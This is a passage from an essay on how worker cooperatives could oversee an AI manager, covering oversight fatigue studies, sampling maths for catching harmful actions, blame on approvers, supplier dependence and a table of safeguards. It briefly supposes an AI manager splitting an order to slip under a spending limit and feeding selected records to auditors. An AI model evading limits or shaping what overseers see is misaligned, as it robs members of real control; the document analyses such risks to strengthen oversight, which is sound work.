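People also have influence because institutions need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence matters at least as much as voting. A state that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to treat them tolerably between elections, and an economy that depends on workers has to pay them. If AI does the work instead, elections could "persist formally but become less meaningful". This could happen without any AI system seizing power, if companies and governments keep choosing whatever is cheaper or faster.

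Owning an organization may not be enough to keep control of its AI manager. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that capital alone does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

As long as the bakery's eight bakers make the bread, they can stop production by refusing to work. If machines made it, the bakers would have only their votes. Those votes would still give them more power than a citizen's vote does, because five of the eight could dismiss the AI manager the same day. The rule of one member, one vote therefore protects people fairly well inside the firm.

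Competition between firms could still weaken members' control over an AI manager. Suppose a cooperative of fifty people spends €30,000 a year on staff to supervise its AI manager, while a rival spends nothing on supervision and charges less. The members might vote to stop supervising. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to weaken most limits on AI, and regard such limits mainly as stopgaps.

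Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening, organise and push back, which can slow or reverse a trend. Arbitrum DAO's members pushed back when they cut the voting power of Event Horizon's AI agents. But every vote there was public, and members who learn about their AI manager mostly from its own reports may not notice a problem in time to act.

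### Knowledge that can move to the centre

Another argument is that AI makes central control more efficient. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all that people know about their own circumstances, so decisions should stay with those people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI can record much of this knowledge and process far more of it at once.

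Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. Central ownership weakens this incentive but makes it easier to coordinate the cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more in total whenever

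λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value she could get on her own, and *K* is the number of cafés headquarters can process information about. With 50 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6 if *K* is 10, but only about 1.2 if AI raises *K* to 50. Below these thresholds, the formula doesn't determine which arrangement is better.

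Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, worked rather like this in the 1980s. Software at headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the chain's co-founder.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also name conditions that favour local control. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as how dough feels or what a customer's face reveals, and AI may have too few examples of rare cases to learn from. Local decisions may be better when messages travel too slowly or conditions change quickly. Laws or people's preferences may also keep humans in charge. AI can also give local workers knowledge that was once held centrally, so a baker with an AI adviser might do the purchasing that once required a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to prevail where the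 parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

In an ordinary firm, a baker loses bargaining power once software contains what she knows. Equal votes give her a considerable advantage in a cooperative, because she keeps her vote regardless of what she knows. But if she stops learning about suppliers because the software already has that information, she becomes less able to judge the AI manager's orders.

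### Four hundred actions a week

Reviewing everything an AI manager does quickly becomes impractical. In an invented example, the AI manager of a fifty-member cooperative takes 400 actions a week, including orders, payments and changes to the rota, and four of them are harmful. A member who spent two minutes on each action would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to check them all.

If she checks a random tenth instead, she needs only 80 minutes, but she has a 90% chance of missing each harmful action. The chance of missing all four is about 0.9⁴, or 66%, so she has about a 34% chance of catching at least one. To raise that to 90%, she would have to check about 175 actions, which would take nearly six hours.

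Random checks are better at catching repeated faults than single ones. If the AI manager makes four harmful decisions every week, a reviewer who checks a random tenth of its decisions has about an 88% chance of finding at least one within five weeks. She would miss a single payment to a fraudster nine times out of ten, and the money may be gone by the next review.

She could use the same 80 minutes better by first checking new suppliers, large payments and anything hard to reverse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. People can approve each decision, watch for exceptions or review overall results. Approval is the strictest method, but it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. People watching for exceptions become less alert over time, and those reviewing overall results discover harm to individuals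 late. At the cooperative, members might approve loans in advance, watch payments as they go out and review the rota once a month.

### How often people catch mistakes

The 34% figure holds only if the member recognises every harmful action she sees, and people seldom did in a recent test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a routine request for permission. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

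The testers were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own money might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with its own automated check. But if the member at the cooperative did no better than the testers, her chance of catching at least one of the four harmful actions would drop from 34% to about 5%. Even if she looked at all 400 actions, her chance would be only 44%, or about 19% if she caught harmful actions at the rate tired testers did.

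Extra checking doesn't always help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced a fault the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. They did more than the required check in 65 of the 71, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. A baker who asks the AI manager whether its order is correct makes the same mistake. In 79% of the cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

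People were more alert just after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. If it is right, an AI manager that usually performs well will make its supervisors less careful.

Better displays may not help owners catch more of an AI manager's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new way of showing people what an agent had done. Their twelve participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed errors were more confident that the agent was right. Experienced people also take short cuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed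 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

Asking people for more approvals can make oversight worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent approve its actions automatically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a simulation to show that sending more decisions to a reviewer who gets tired can make a system less safe. The paper did not study people, but its result fits those from Anthropic's testers.

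Members would probably pay more attention to one monthly purchasing plan than to hundreds of orders. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3% of its requests for permission but 39% of the plans it proposes, though some no doubt reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a related finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

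In the longer term, supervisors may lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over. Sceptics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent acts while people are still trying to follow it. Their evidence that AI agents in particular erode skills is early and relies partly on people's own reports.

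### Blame for the person who approved it

The person who approves an AI manager's actions may be blamed for harmful ones she fails to catch. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

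One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Elish argues that blaming the pilots for their mistakes hides how much the automation contributed to them.

Suppose Ana, a baker, approves 40 payments after a night shift, and one sends €8,000 to a fraudster. The log shows her name next to it. Her colleagues may have saved money by leaving all the approvals to her, and they now have a reason to blame the loss on her carelessness. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that a final approval step does not make someone meaningfully responsible if they don't understand the work well enough to judge it.

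The cooperative's rules should therefore ask whether Ana had enough time and information to judge the payment, and whether she could have refused it without trouble. If not, the board that set her workload should answer for the loss. The rules could also protect her from repaying losses caused by honest mistakes. They shouldn't excuse a supervisor who had time to read everything but approved it unread.

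### What the supplier can change

Members may supervise their AI manager well and still depend on the company that supplies its model. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a week later, new sessions of its coding agent on several plans would by default use an automated check to decide whether to allow each action, instead of asking the user. Users who had fixed their own setting could keep it. The change may well have made most users safer, but a cooperative whose bylaws required a member to approve every command would have had one week's notice.

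Tests that members ran on an AI manager can also become unreliable when the supplier replaces the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that some oversight techniques rely on features of current models that may not last.

The supplier's power over prices depends on how hard it is for the cooperative to leave. If moving its records, testing another model and retraining its members would cost €6,000, the supplier could raise the price by almost €500 a month and switching still wouldn't pay for itself within a year. The members can reduce that cost by keeping their records, instructions and supplier contacts in ordinary files outside the supplier's system.

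Once a cooperative has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't change that copy or switch it off, so the cooperative can keep the same version for as long as it likes and test a replacement before adopting it. The licence may still restrict how the cooperative uses the model, and somebody has to pay for the computers and keep the software secure. If the cooperative rents the computers, it depends on the hosting company instead of the developer, though it can usually move the model to another host.

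Members can't read a model's biases from its weights. A downloaded model that favours certain suppliers will keep favouring them until somebody notices and corrects it. Open weights also don't help if only one member knows how to run the system, because the others depend on her.

Another answer, suggested by Hansmann's theory, is for customers to own the supplier. Twenty cooperatives could share the cost of hosting an open-weight model, much as the Inference Cooperative's members share the cost of buying access. They would have to agree on upgrades and prices, but no outside owner could profit from making it hard for them to leave.

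### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | One large or irreversible mistake | Members forget to list a dangerous decision, or approve whatever the AI manager recommends |
| Expiry dates on mandates | Powers that continue because nobody reconsiders them | Members renew the mandate out of habit |
| Independent audit | Faults and misleading reports that build up over time | The auditor sees only records that the AI manager selected |
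| Rotation of overseers | Fatigue, and one person becoming too powerful | New overseers know too little |
| Rehearsed return to human management | Dependence on the AI manager and its supplier | The rehearsal is too easy |

Reserving decisions for members takes little effort and works best when only a few decisions are reserved. The bank or other software should enforce these restrictions where possible, as the Inference Cooperative's permission ladder does for access to its server. Spending limits should apply to the total of related purchases, so that the AI manager can't avoid a €5,000 limit by splitting a €12,000 order into three of €4,000. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, which would make it harder for members to simply agree with it.

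If an AI manager's mandate has an expiry date, decisions return to people unless they vote to renew it, as they would with an AI delegate in a DAO. Renewal is also a good time to adjust the manager's powers. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company where more than 20 teams worked with a shared AI agent. They found a sense among users that the agent should earn its independence gradually. A cooperative could start with a purchasing limit of €200 a week and raise it to €600 after a good first term, though success with small orders is only weak evidence that the manager can handle large ones.

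An audit should test the people as well as the AI manager. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. If an auditor plants 20 false invoices over six months and the overseers stop only three, the board learns that the overseers' approval is weak evidence that an invoice is genuine. The auditor should also compare the AI manager's summaries with original records obtained directly from the bank and the suppliers. But planting errors is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge staff, so a union would reasonably want a rule against that.

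Rotating overseers addresses fatigue and Michels's worry about officials who become indispensable, but it can put inexperienced people in charge. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A cooperative could train three overseers and replace one every few months, so two always know the job. Overseers also shouldn't approve decisions that benefit them personally, such as a matching rule that sends more rides to an overseer who drives for the cooperative.

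The rehearsed return to human management probably deserves the most money, because the other safeguards depend on it. If the members can't run the business without the AI manager, they can't credibly threaten to leave its supplier or refuse to renew its mandate. The shutdown duties in the Delaware draft would not solve this, because a bakery could switch off its AI agent and still have nobody who knows how to order flour.

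A cooperative of fifty members could rehearse for a failure of its AI manager by working without it one day a month, with members placing orders, arranging shifts and making payments themselves. If the AI manager normally saves €300 a day, the twelve days would cost €3,600 a year, or €72 per member. The practice would also help members keep the skills they need to judge the AI manager's work. Some rehearsals should be unannounced, because a real failure would come without warning.

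Some businesses cannot go back to doing everything by hand. A drivers' cooperative with thousands of rides a day could not dispatch them all by telephone, but it could keep a simple program that sends the nearest driver and practise switching to it.

All of these safeguards cost money that a less careful rival can save, and Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure. Reserved decisions and expiry dates cost little, so a cooperative short of money should start with them and add a few rehearsals. If a rehearsal goes badly or overseers miss most of the planted errors, the members should reduce the AI manager's mandate before they add more approvals. A tired overseer who misses most of the bad payments when checking 40 is unlikely to do better when checking 80.
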